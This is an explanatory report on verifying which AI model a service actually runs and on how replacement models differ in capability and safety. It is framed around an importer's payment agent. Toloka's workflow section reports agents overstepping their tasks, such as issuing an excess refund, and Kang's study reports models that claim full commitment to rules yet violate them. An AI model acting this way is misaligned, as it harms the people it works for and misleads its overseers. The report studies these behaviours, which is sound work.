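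Suppose Fable 5 sees on an invoice that the supplier's bank details have changed. It suspects fraud and decides to wait until somebody confirms the new account by telephone, but writes only "awaiting confirmation" in the conversation. An email then arrives, supposedly from the supplier, confirming the account. If the next request falls back to Opus 4.8, that model may accept the email and pay. Fable 5 might have remembered why the email wasn't enough, or at least been more likely to work it out again. Opus 4.8 could have handled the whole task safely if it had made the plan itself and written down the reason.

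Even without a misunderstanding, a few steps by a weaker model can noticeably lower the chance of success. Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all go right, and the stronger model succeeds at each with probability 99.9% and the weaker one with 99%. The stronger model finishes the task about 95.1% of the time. If the weaker model takes over ten of the steps, the figure is

0.999⁴⁰ × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 86.9%

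The failure rate has nearly tripled, although the stronger model still did four-fifths of the work. The importer would find this hard to diagnose from a log that recorded one model name for the whole task.

As with outages, it also matters whether the switches cluster. Anthropic's first bug was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in that conversation tended to go there too. If 0.8% of requests had been misrouted independently, about a third of 50-call tasks would have had at least one call sent to the wrong server. Stickiness concentrated the misrouted requests in fewer tasks, which were more likely to fail but also easier for an operator to notice.

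Safety routing involves a similar choice. OpenAI at first applied its cyber checks to whole accounts, and said it planned to check individual requests in most cases. Customers would then keep the stronger model for every request the classifier doesn't flag, which is fairer to someone who triggers the check only once. But request-level checks can switch an agent back and forth between models within a single task, which account-level checks avoid.

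## How a customer can test which model is answering

Suppose the importer learns that the contractor who built its treasury agent buys model access from a reseller. The reseller advertises Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. The importer wants to know whether that model is really judging its invoices. It can send prompts and read replies, but a single reply isn't enough to tell, because a weaker model could also have written "hold the payment".

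A large number of replies can be more informative. A language model draws each reply at random from a probability distribution over possible texts, and two models rarely have the same distribution. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state the customer's problem as a choice between two hypotheses:

H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x

H₁: P_actual(y | x) ≠ P_spec(y | x) for some prompt x

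Here y is a reply, P_actual is the distribution of replies from the API, and P_spec is the distribution of replies from the named model. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it rejects H₀ when the service is honest, and its power is how often it rejects H₀ when the service is cheating. Most tests aim for a false-alarm rate of 5%. None of them measures how well the model checks invoices.

### Asking the model its name

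The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues put questions such as "Who are you?" to four open models, 500 times each. The models could name their family or developer, but they correctly answered questions about their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. A reseller that sells a small model as a larger one from the same family would therefore probably pass this test. A system prompt can also make a model give a different name. The model name in the API response is also unreliable, because the reseller controls that field.

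Closer analysis of the text doesn't help much in detecting a compressed copy of the same model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish models from their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers did about as well as chance. Benchmarks were not much better at telling them apart. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 88.4% on school mathematics problems, and its 8-bit version scored 87.5%.

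A customer can't reliably identify a model by turning off the randomness and checking whether the service's replies match those of a downloaded copy word for word, because differences in hardware and software can change the words. When Cai and colleagues tried this with two models and 100 prompts, the replies from API services never matched their local ones exactly.

### Comparing two sets of replies

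A statistical test allows for some variation. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the named model, then compute the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets of replies:

MMD² = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(u, v)]

Here u and u′ are replies from the trusted copy, v and v′ are replies from the service, and k measures how similar two replies are, for example by counting the positions where they have the same token. The first two terms measure how similar each source's replies are to one another, and the last measures how similar the trusted copy's replies are to the service's. If both sources draw their replies from the same distribution, the terms cancel.

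Suppose the reply is a single word, and the trusted copy answers "pay" 80% of the time and "hold" 20%, while the service answers "pay" 60% and "hold" 40%. Two replies from the trusted copy match with probability 0.68, two from the service with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. The formula adds the first two probabilities and subtracts twice the third, which gives 0.68 + 0.52 − 1.12 = 0.08.

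Chance alone would also produce some difference in a small sample. The importer therefore pools all the replies, shuffles them into two new groups and recomputes the figure, repeating the shuffle perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a figure at least as large as the original, the test rejects H₀.

With an average of 10 replies per prompt, this test had a median power of 77.4% against the changes that Gao and colleagues tried. They also used it to find that 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints in summer 2024 differed from the weights Meta had released. But the power drops quickly if a service switches models for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when an 8-bit version of the model answered 20% of requests.

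A customer can also compare an agent's choice of tools. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a model 20 situations in which several tools would do the same job, record its choice 50 times in each, and apply the same kind of test to the frequencies. The 1,000 requests typically cost less than a dollar. Adding a system prompt changes a model's wording more than its choice of tools, so this method should raise fewer false alarms. In 15 trials that changed only the system prompt, it raised one false alarm, while Gao's test raised ten.

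Those trials used only five small models, and a later study had less encouraging results. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method and found that it wrongly flagged 20% of honest services even when they ran the model in its default configuration.

### Ranking one reply among a hundred

Gao's test needs several replies to each prompt. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one from the service, and can use ordinary questions:

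1. Send a prompt to the service once, and generate 100 replies to it with a local copy of the named model.
2. For each token in each reply, find its rank in the local copy's list of likely next tokens. The reply's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so a reply made entirely of first choices scores zero.
3. Let r be the share of local replies that score lower than the service's reply, with ties broken at random.
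4. Repeat with about 100 prompts, and test whether the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the named model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones. A substitute tends to choose words that the local copy finds unlikely, which pushes r towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the values are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ[(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

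Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value of r. With four prompts, evenly spread values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the importer finds 0.70, 0.85, 0.93 and 0.98 instead, ω² is about 0.68. With an honest service, ω² would exceed 0.46 less than 5% of the time, so the test rejects H₀.

The rank test is less sensitive than Gao's test to trivial differences in format. When one service left out the space at the start of each reply, Gao's test flagged it every time, while the rank test flagged it in only 19% of trials. Neither test reliably detects mild compression. Averaged over every possible share of substituted requests, the rank test's power was 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit versions of three models. Against 8-bit versions of two of them, it was about 0.05, no better than the test's false-alarm rate.

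### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the log probability of each token, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the customer repeatedly requests a single token of output, averages the log probability of each candidate token, and checks whether the averages change over time. The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods.

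A made-up example shows why checking log probabilities can take so few requests. Suppose a model begins its verdict on a test invoice with "pay" 90% of the time, and an update lowers this to 88%. A customer who saw only the text would need nearly 4,000 replies from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The log probability of "pay", however, would fall from −0.105 to −0.128. This value varies a little between identical requests, but if the variation is small enough, a customer who can see it could detect the change with a few requests.

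The method compares the service's results with its own earlier ones, so it needs no copy of the weights and works on closed models. But it can't identify the model, and an alarm may only mean that the provider has moved to different chips or software. It also works only if the provider returns token probabilities. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none.

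### Honest providers that look dishonest

A provider can run the right weights and still fail these tests if it uses a different temperature, discourages repetition, adds its own system prompt, or switches off the model's reasoning. Each of these changes the distribution of replies, so P_actual no longer equals P_spec.

Collecting more data makes false alarms more common, because with enough replies a test will detect any difference from its reference, even a harmless one. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services running open models with a single reference configuration, the average false-alarm rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as they quadrupled the number of tasks. Comparing the services with every permitted configuration kept the rate below 4%.

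*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates what share of a reseller's requests go to a substitute model. It counts false alarms only for endpoints that use its reference configuration, which turns the model's thinking off or down as far as possible. An honest reseller might leave thinking on, so a low published false-alarm rate may not reflect how often the test would wrongly flag real resellers.

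*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces H₀ with the broader hypothesis that the replies come from the named model under at least one configuration c in a set C of legitimate ones. Each test uses 16 to 19 configurations. The method relies on the tendency of a provider's settings to shift all of its replies together, whereas occasional substitution produces a few individually unusual replies.

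A local copy of the named model reads each reply and calculates how surprising it is. For token t, the surprisal s is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gave it. With H for the surprisal the copy would expect at that point and σ² for its variance, the score for the whole reply is

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

A z score of 3 means the reply is three standard deviations more surprising than the copy's own replies are on average. The method uses the copy to calculate z at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, then chooses the temperature at which the scores of all the replies add up to nearly zero. This removes most of the shift caused by the provider's settings.

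The method then counts K, the number of replies that still score above 3, and compares it with a threshold:

τ = max over c in C of q₀.₉₅(K | c)

To set the alarm threshold, τ, the auditor generates honest replies locally under each configuration and counts how many look strange (K). The auditor finds the 95th percentile of K for each configuration and uses the largest as τ. In the main tests, τ was between five and eight replies out of 200. If the reseller sends one request in ten to a substitute, about 20 of the 200 replies come from it, and the test raises an alarm if enough of them look strange when checked against the local copy.

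Mei and colleagues tried this on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and collected 143,955 responses. They treated 26 endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter as honest, based on the providers' descriptions and a short check that each endpoint applied the temperature setting. No endpoint's false-alarm rate exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one graphics chip. Gao's test and the rank test, recalibrated to allow the same configurations, had no power to detect substitution in the main comparisons on short replies.

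However, the researchers simulated the cheating by mixing real replies from six substitute models with replies they had generated from the named model, so the results don't show how often the test would catch a real reseller. The three settings with lower power all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of one of the named models, so a reseller that quietly kept an old version running would be among the hardest to catch.

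### How many alarms are true

When cheating is rare, even a good test can flag many honest endpoints. Suppose 5% of endpoints cheat by sending a tenth of their requests to a substitute model, and a test catches 69% of them but also flags 6.9% of the honest endpoints. Out of 1,000 endpoints, the test would flag about 35 of the 50 that cheat and about 66 of the 950 that don't. Only about a third of the flags would be correct, so an importer that dropped its reseller after one flag would probably be punishing an honest company.

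This calculation is pessimistic because the two numbers come from different parts of the study and 0.069 was the rate for the worst honest endpoint. The table repeats the calculation for each combination of model and reply length. It still uses the worst honest endpoint, but with the power against the main substitute that Mei and colleagues tested.

| Model and replies | Highest false-alarm rate | Power | True alarms if 5% cheat |
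|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 0.035 | 0.33 | 33% |
| Qwen, long | 0.002 | 0.69 | 95% |
| Gemma, short | 0.003 | 0.89 | 94% |
| Gemma, long | 0.069 | 1.00 | 43% |

A second audit can help. If its errors were independent of the first audit's, and the importer acted only when both raised an alarm, the share of alarms that were correct would rise from about 34% to 84% in the pessimistic case. However, the two audits together would catch only 48% of cheaters. An importer that audited every month and acted on any single alarm would have a 58% chance of accusing an honest reseller at least once in a year.

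But the errors are often not independent. One provider that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, so repeating the audit with long replies would nearly always repeat the false alarm. Suppose ten of the 950 honest endpoints behave like this on long replies. After two audits, only about 62% of the remaining suspects are cheating, instead of 84%. Further audits would soon clear the other honest endpoints, but these ten would almost always fail again.

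A test can also miss the same substitution repeatedly. When Qwen3.6-27B ran on its developer's own platform, the test caught it in at most 7% of audits with long replies, even when it answered a quarter of the auditor's 400 requests.

After a failed test, the importer would learn more from a different kind of evidence than from running the test again. It could ask the reseller for its settings, or count the tokens in its own prompt and compare the result with the number the service reports. Wang and colleagues used this comparison to look for hidden system prompts, and found extra tokens at five of nine endpoints. Extra tokens don't rule out substitution, but they suggest a hidden system prompt, which could also make the test fail.

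### Closed models

The rank test and API-TAIL need the weights, so the importer can't use them to check GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. For a closed model, the usual reference is the developer's own API, which is good enough for checking a reseller. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models from OpenAI and found no significant difference in which tools they chose.

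Lu and colleagues designed their method for coding agents, and it can also use the developer's API as its reference. They list the configurations that a provider may use, run the named model in each, and reject the provider's claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. In tests that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, the false-alarm rate was acceptable in all 18 settings. But an agent's ordinary work was sometimes not enough to identify its model. When Opus 5 answered under the name of Opus 5.5, the method detected the substitution only from additional test questions, never from the model's behaviour on coding tasks.

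These tests cannot establish that OpenAI itself is running the model it names, because OpenAI supplies both the service and the reference. If OpenAI changed a model everywhere at once, the replies from every route would still match. The importer could detect a change by comparing today's replies with last month's, but it would have to rely on OpenAI to explain what had changed.

A customer that bought the whole agent from a software company may not even be able to choose the prompts. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) addresses this case using only the reasoning summaries that a service shows its users.

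A dishonest provider can also weaken an audit, so passing one doesn't prove the provider is honest. Even a reliable audit describes the service as a whole and can't show which model approved a particular €4,200 payment.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware could provide more direct evidence. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Before it answers requests, the hardware computes a hash of the software and model weights it has loaded, and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The hash is a short string that changes if the software or weights change. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against the one published for the named model. The encrypted connection must end inside the same environment, so the customer knows the replies come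 from there.

This would prove which weights and software produced each reply, including the one that approved the €4,200 payment. It would also avoid the problem of honest providers with unusual settings, provided the hash covers those settings. The customer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. The developer of a closed model could publish a hash without the weights, which would let the importer confirm that the model hadn't changed since last month. The hash wouldn't show how the developer had trained the model or whether the model was any good.

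The protection appears to slow the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, total output fell by less than 3%, but the wait for the first token rose by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%. The slowdown could be different for a large model spread over many chips.

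Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support attestation, but a customer can use it only if the provider offers it. In 2025, Cai and colleagues considered this dependence on the provider the main barrier. The provider also needs software that outsiders can inspect, because a hash of secret code shows only that the code hasn't changed. A reseller that cheats has no reason to offer any of this, so the customer would have to make attestation a condition of buying.

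## Whether a replacement model does the same work as well

Even if the importer could prove which model was answering, it would still need to know whether that model can do the treasury agent's work. A replacement often scores higher on benchmarks than the old model, but a benchmark score is an average over many tasks. Let g be the share of tasks that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right, and l the share that it used to get right and now gets wrong. The score then changes by

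Δ = g − l

A rise of two points could mean that two tasks in 100 improved and none got worse, or that 12 improved and 10 got worse.

What the new model does worse probably matters more to the importer than what it does better. The importer built the agent around the old model, giving it the jobs that model did well and leaving the rest to people. Perhaps a bookkeeper handles invoices in foreign currencies because the old model kept misreading them. A new model that reads them correctly saves nothing until someone gives those invoices to the agent. But if the new model is worse at spotting duplicate invoices, the agent can pay one on the first day.

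### Gains and losses in every upgrade

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured both sides of this difference for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The study used 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Because replies to the same prompt vary, it ran each of the 900 items 50 times on each model, changing only the model's name in the request.

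The researchers called a change reliable only if it met two conditions. First, it had to pass Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce so large a difference between two sets of 50 replies. They corrected for the number of items so that at most about 5% of the changes that passed should be false. Second, the success rate had to move by at least 20 percentage points. An item that fell from 45 correct replies to 30 would count, while one that fell from 45 to 42 would not. As a check, they shuffled the model labels 1,000 times. In each comparison, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes.

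| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
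| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons contained both gains and losses. If a company had 1,000 types of task that behaved like the SuperGPQA questions, switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would improve 82 of them and worsen 50, while raising the average by 2.3 points.

The balance of gains and losses could be worse for tasks a company has already automated. A task can improve by 20 points only if the old model failed it at least 20% of the time, so a task the old model got right 95% of the time can appear only among the losses.

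The second upgrade also reversed some changes from the first. On Omni-MATH, 23% of items changed reliably in the first upgrade and 24% in the second, but only 15% differed between GPT-5.4 and Sol. A customer who took both upgrades might have rewritten a prompt to fix a problem that the next version didn't have.

An importer who ran each test only once would get a poor picture of these changes. Xu and Wu randomly drew one of the 50 replies for each item and model. Only 87 of the 202 reliable losses across the nine comparisons appeared as a right answer turning wrong. Another 88 items with no established loss also went from right to wrong, and eight of those items had reliably improved.

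These shares may not carry over to an agent's tasks. Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks with problems that the models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. In their trials, this was true of 70% of Omni-MATH problems but only 7% of questions from the widely used MMLU-Pro. An agent with easy work might therefore see far fewer changes. An agent also repeats some tasks much more than others. If the treasury agent spends most of its time matching invoices to purchase orders, one loss there could matter more than dozens elsewhere.

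Steps in an agent's task also depend on each other. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), coding agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Some of this gap is presumably because hard tasks are hard throughout, but an early mistake can also spoil later steps that the model could otherwise do. An agent can sometimes notice and correct a mistake, though, so the benchmark shares could be too high or too low for the importer.

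### Right answers in the wrong format

IFBench tests each reply exactly as written to get a strict score, then repeats the test after a fixed set of small changes to the reply's format to get a loose score. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04, so nearly all of the loss was in exact formatting.

A small change in how a model formats its replies might not matter to a person reading them, but it can make a scaffold's parser fail. For example, GPT-4 began to capitalise "yes" in 2023, which could have caused such a failure.

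The importer's parser could accept more variations in format, which is sensible for a stray capital letter but risky for an amount. In Germany "4.200" means four thousand two hundred, but most software reads it as 4.2, so accepting it could lead to a supplier being paid €4.20 instead of €4,200.

Format problems can be easy to fix once someone finds them. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint rejected two of OpenAI's open models because they couldn't consistently produce the XML the product needed. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but adding examples of correct output to the prompt solved it, and Verint chose that model as the main replacement.

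### Workflows in which the new model did too much

The treasury agent also changes records and sends money, which a question-and-answer benchmark doesn't test. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, published in July 2026, covers work closer to this. Toloka, which sells AI evaluations, built 711 workflows in six areas, including airlines, logistics and human resources at a bank. The agent had to read records and company policy, call tools, and leave a database in exactly the state an expert had specified. Each model tried each workflow five times.

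On the workflows Toloka used, GPT-5.5 succeeded 65.7% of the time at medium reasoning effort and GPT-5.6 Sol 62.0%, a loss of 3.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.7). At a higher effort setting, the loss was 4.0 points. OpenAI had described GPT-5.6 as offering "stronger agent performance" with minimal changes to the scaffold, and Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of the eight public agent tests that Toloka compared. All 11 of the other upgrades that Toloka examined, from seven companies, raised the success rate on the same workflows.

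Toloka then counted the largest reversals across both Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model. In 123 cases, GPT-5.5 had succeeded at least four times out of five and its successor at most once. The opposite happened in 30 cases.

| What went wrong | Cases out of 123 |
|---|---|
| Did more than the task required | 39 to 43 |
| Wrote a wrong value | 30 to 31 |
| Found the right rule but misapplied it | 23 to 28 |
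| Left out a step or stopped early | 16 to 17 |
| Made a defensible choice on an ambiguous task | 4 |
| Failed to find the information | 3 to 4 |

The ranges come from two separate reviews of the same cases. The first two rows make up 56% to 60% of the total, less than the two-thirds Toloka claims. In one case the agent correctly worked out that a $35 fee was non-refundable and that the customer was owed $662, but then refunded $697.

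An error like that would pass the importer's payment limit. The share of runs with an exact duplicate tool call also rose, from 19% with GPT-5.5 to between 24% and 30%. The importer's idempotency keys can stop a second payment of the same invoice, but not a first payment of the wrong amount.

Sol lost almost nothing on the hardest fifth of the workflows and only 1.3 points on the easiest fifth. Its largest loss, 7.9 points, was on workflows that other models usually complete. Companies are more likely to have automated these than the hardest ones, so the average loss may understate the harm to existing customers.

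Toloka ran GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, so it can't rule out a change in OpenAI's service between the two. Claude agents did the reviews behind the table, and they knew which model had produced each run. Toloka also has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks aren't enough. But it looked for faults in its own grading and disclosed five tasks that might be affected. In one of them, a run failed because a timestamp was missing only its time zone. Excluding these tasks changed the main results by no more than 0.2 points.

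### An old prompt on a new model

A prompt that suits one model may not suit its successor. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept two prompts fixed while changing the model. Each model graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its grades with those of human assessors. One prompt asked for a grade directly. The other asked the model to rate how well the passage answered a set of questions, and the grade came from those ratings.

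Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini raised or lowered agreement with human grades depending on the prompt. With the direct prompt, exact agreement fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. With the question-based prompt, it rose from 39.0% to 45.1% on the first set and from 50.4% to 51.4% on the second.

Yu and colleagues report a 28.0% regression rate for the direct prompt and describe it as a share of the old model's correct grades. That description can't be right, because losing 28% of about 58 correct grades in every 100 would lower agreement by at most 16 points, and it fell by about 21. The figure is consistent with a share of all grades, which would mean that GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of the grades that GPT-4o Mini had got right.

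Smaller updates caused fewer regressions. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the regression rate with the direct prompt was only 2.3%. The researchers had a Gemini model sort these regressions by cause and checked 50 of its labels by hand. Of the regressions with the direct prompt, 4.6% were formatting failures. Of those with the question-based prompt, 18.3% contained sound reasoning followed by a grade that contradicted it, much like the $697 refund.

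Verint's experience was better. Qwen3-32B was about 10 points more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku on the company's own questions, with a 90% interval of 4 to 16. The old prompt worked well with the new models, and Casey and colleagues found no clear improvement from rewriting it for one of them, by hand or with optimisation software. But Claude 3 Haiku was an old, small model, so it was easier to beat. The test also used only a few dozen of the company's questions, too few to show which kinds the new models answered less reliably.

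Other experiments on moving prompts between models give mixed results. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model helped another in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt it in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average accuracy loss of 1.4% when 11 models used prompts tuned for one another.

### Moving to a cheaper model

The importer may also move to a weaker model on purpose, to save money or because its first choice is unavailable. In an announcement quoted by Willison, OpenAI promoted its smaller models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, as more affordable. On Toloka's workflows, replacing GPT-5.5 with Terra lowered the success rate by 8.7 points at medium effort and 6.7 at the higher setting, roughly twice the loss with Sol. The higher setting raised Terra's success rate by 2.5 points but made no measurable difference to Sol's, so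 paying for more reasoning may help with one model and not another.

Returning to an older model of the same family can do just as much harm. Yu and colleagues found a regression rate of 6.7% when they moved from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 with the direct prompt, and 21.8% when they moved back. Going back recovers the tasks that the upgrade broke but loses those it fixed, which swaps g and l in the formula for Δ. The 15.1-point gap between the two rates is therefore the newer model's lead in accuracy.

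### Memory that another model wrote

When a new model inherits a memory store, how much of the store remains useful can depend on its format. Goyal and Ray tested this with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 48 synthetic histories with 160 questions each, and used random codes as answers so that neither model could know them from training. They stored each history in four formats: the full transcript, searchable chunks of it, notes written by a model, and facts in a fixed schema. For the last two formats, each model answered questions from its own store and from the other model's.

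| Format | Model answering | Accuracy with its own store | Accuracy with the other model's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed schema | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed schema | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Llama gained 9.91 points when it switched to Qwen's notes, and Qwen lost 13.28 when it switched to Llama's. Averaging the two changes would have hidden them almost completely. Which model wrote the notes seems to have mattered more than whether a different model read them, since both models scored about 47% with Qwen's notes and 34% to 38% with Llama's. In a preliminary trial, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions and Llama's kept 64.5%. Rewriting the notes in the new reader's style didn't help.

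The fixed-schema records transferred almost unchanged, but Goyal and Ray designed the schema for these particular histories. A schema for suppliers might have fields for the account number and payment terms, but no field for noting that one supplier always sends a corrected invoice a week later.

A search index can also lose accuracy in an upgrade. Many agents find relevant memories with an embedding model, which turns each piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Lists from different embedding models can't be compared reliably, even when they have the same length and the software reports no error. When Goyal and Ray moved a whole index to a newer embedding model, accuracy rose by 11.90 points, compared with 4.96 points when only half of the index was converted.

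Half of the full gain would be 5.95, and mixing the two kinds of list appears to have lowered the gain only about a point below that. The greater danger is that a conversion stops partway and nobody notices.

If a fact is missing from the notes, only the original history can restore it. Goyal and Ray counted a repair as successful if the new model then reached 90% of the accuracy it achieved with its own fresh notes. Rewriting the old notes without the history never succeeded in any of the 48 cases, in either direction. With the history, Qwen repaired Llama's notes in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama repaired none of Qwen's because it reached its output limit every time. The importer should therefore keep the history and check that its new model can process it. A full history contains bank details and private correspondence, so it needs encryption, restricted access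 and a deletion date.

These two models are far weaker than the ones a treasury agent would probably use. A stronger model might leave less out of its notes, so 13 points isn't a reliable estimate for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The histories were also short enough for both models to read in full. With years of records, even a strong model would have to choose what to omit.

### Habits picked up from the history

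A replacement model can also copy how its predecessor worked. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model handle a conversation up to the last turn, then gave that turn to another model. On a test of following instructions, the switch changed the success rate by −8 to +13 points, depending on the pair of models.

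In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models between sessions of longer jobs in shopping, travel planning and web search. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, began to write more detailed search queries after it inherited the history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B. When the larger model inherited the smaller one's history, it mentioned budgets and verification less often, almost as rarely as the smaller model did. The strong model generally did worse after taking over from a weak one, and the weak model did better after taking over from a strong one. This held even among runs with the same successes and failures before the switch, so mistakes in the history weren't the whole cause.

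Keeping the full history is therefore different from showing all of it to the new model. When the small Qwen model took over from the large one, it completed 28.6% of the remaining tasks with the full history and 14.7% with a summary. When the large model took over from the small one, it completed 23.7% with the full history and 29.9% with a summary. The large model did better than either when it had handled every session itself.

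This affects an agent that falls back to a weaker model during an outage and later returns to its main one. Choi and colleagues tested a method for such repeated switches. The weaker model gets the full history, but when the stronger model returns, it gets its own earlier work unchanged and only a summary of the weaker model's work. On the shopping tasks, with the large Qwen model going first, the method raised the score from 45.6% to 50.3%.

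The researchers couldn't include current Claude, GPT or Gemini models because their standard interfaces don't reveal the raw reasoning. An importer that falls back from one of these models could be at a disadvantage, since the next model would receive the earlier actions and results without the reasoning behind them. In the experiment, removing the large Qwen model's reasoning from the history cut the small model's score from 28.6% to 12.5%.

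## Whether a replacement model behaves as safely

A replacement that checks invoices as well as the old model may still be less safe. For the importer's treasury agent, safety requires at least three things. The model should refuse harmful requests, such as one from an employee who wants to disguise a payment to himself as a supplier's invoice. It should follow the importer's rules under pressure, even if a manager insists on paying at once without a purchase order. It should also resist prompt injection, that is, ignore instructions hidden in a document or web page.

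An upgrade can improve one safety property and weaken another. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the model refused malicious requests better than Opus 4.7 but was somewhat less robust to prompt injection. Anthropic says its safeguards close the gap in practice. Anyone who tested only refusals would have missed the drop in robustness.

### The same rules on three models

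Kang and colleagues tested whether an agent still follows its rules when its model changes. They gave three open-weight models the same carried state, made up of a persona that treats rules as non-negotiable and a memory of three occasions when the agent had resisted pressure to cut corners. The 96 test items covered 12 regulated domains, with one scenario for each domain. Some items added pressure, such as urgency, a manager's demand, or an argument that the rule wasn't legitimate.

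In each run, the model first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose from a list of options and responded to a challenge to its choice. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the final choice followed the rules. Kang and colleagues ran each item five times on each model under four conditions: with the carried state, with the same state in a fresh session, without the state, and with an added reminder, for a total of 5,760 runs.

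| Model | Followed the rules | Violations per 10,000 decisions | Effect of persona and memory (points) | Effect of reminder (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 97.1% | 290 | +5.8 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | 550 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | 620 | −0.2 | +1.5 |

Moving from Gemma to GLM would therefore more than double the number of violations. Most invoices involve no pressure, so the treasury agent might make only ten decisions like these in a month. If the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one violation in that month would be about 25% with Gemma (1 − 0.971¹⁰) and 47% with GLM.

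The importer couldn't find this out by asking the models. In every run, the judge rated the model's stated commitment to the rules at 4 or 5 out of 5, and the three models averaged between 4.90 and 4.98.

Restarting an agent with the same model changed compliance by at most 0.8 points. Compliance differed by 3.3 points between Gemma and GLM, and by 2.5 points between Gemma and DeepSeek. Kang and colleagues counted both differences as drift because they were larger than the restart changes and statistically distinguishable from zero. They did not count the 0.7-point difference between DeepSeek and GLM.

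Even so, DeepSeek and GLM may not be interchangeable, because two models with similar compliance rates can break different rules. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests for which the outcome changes:

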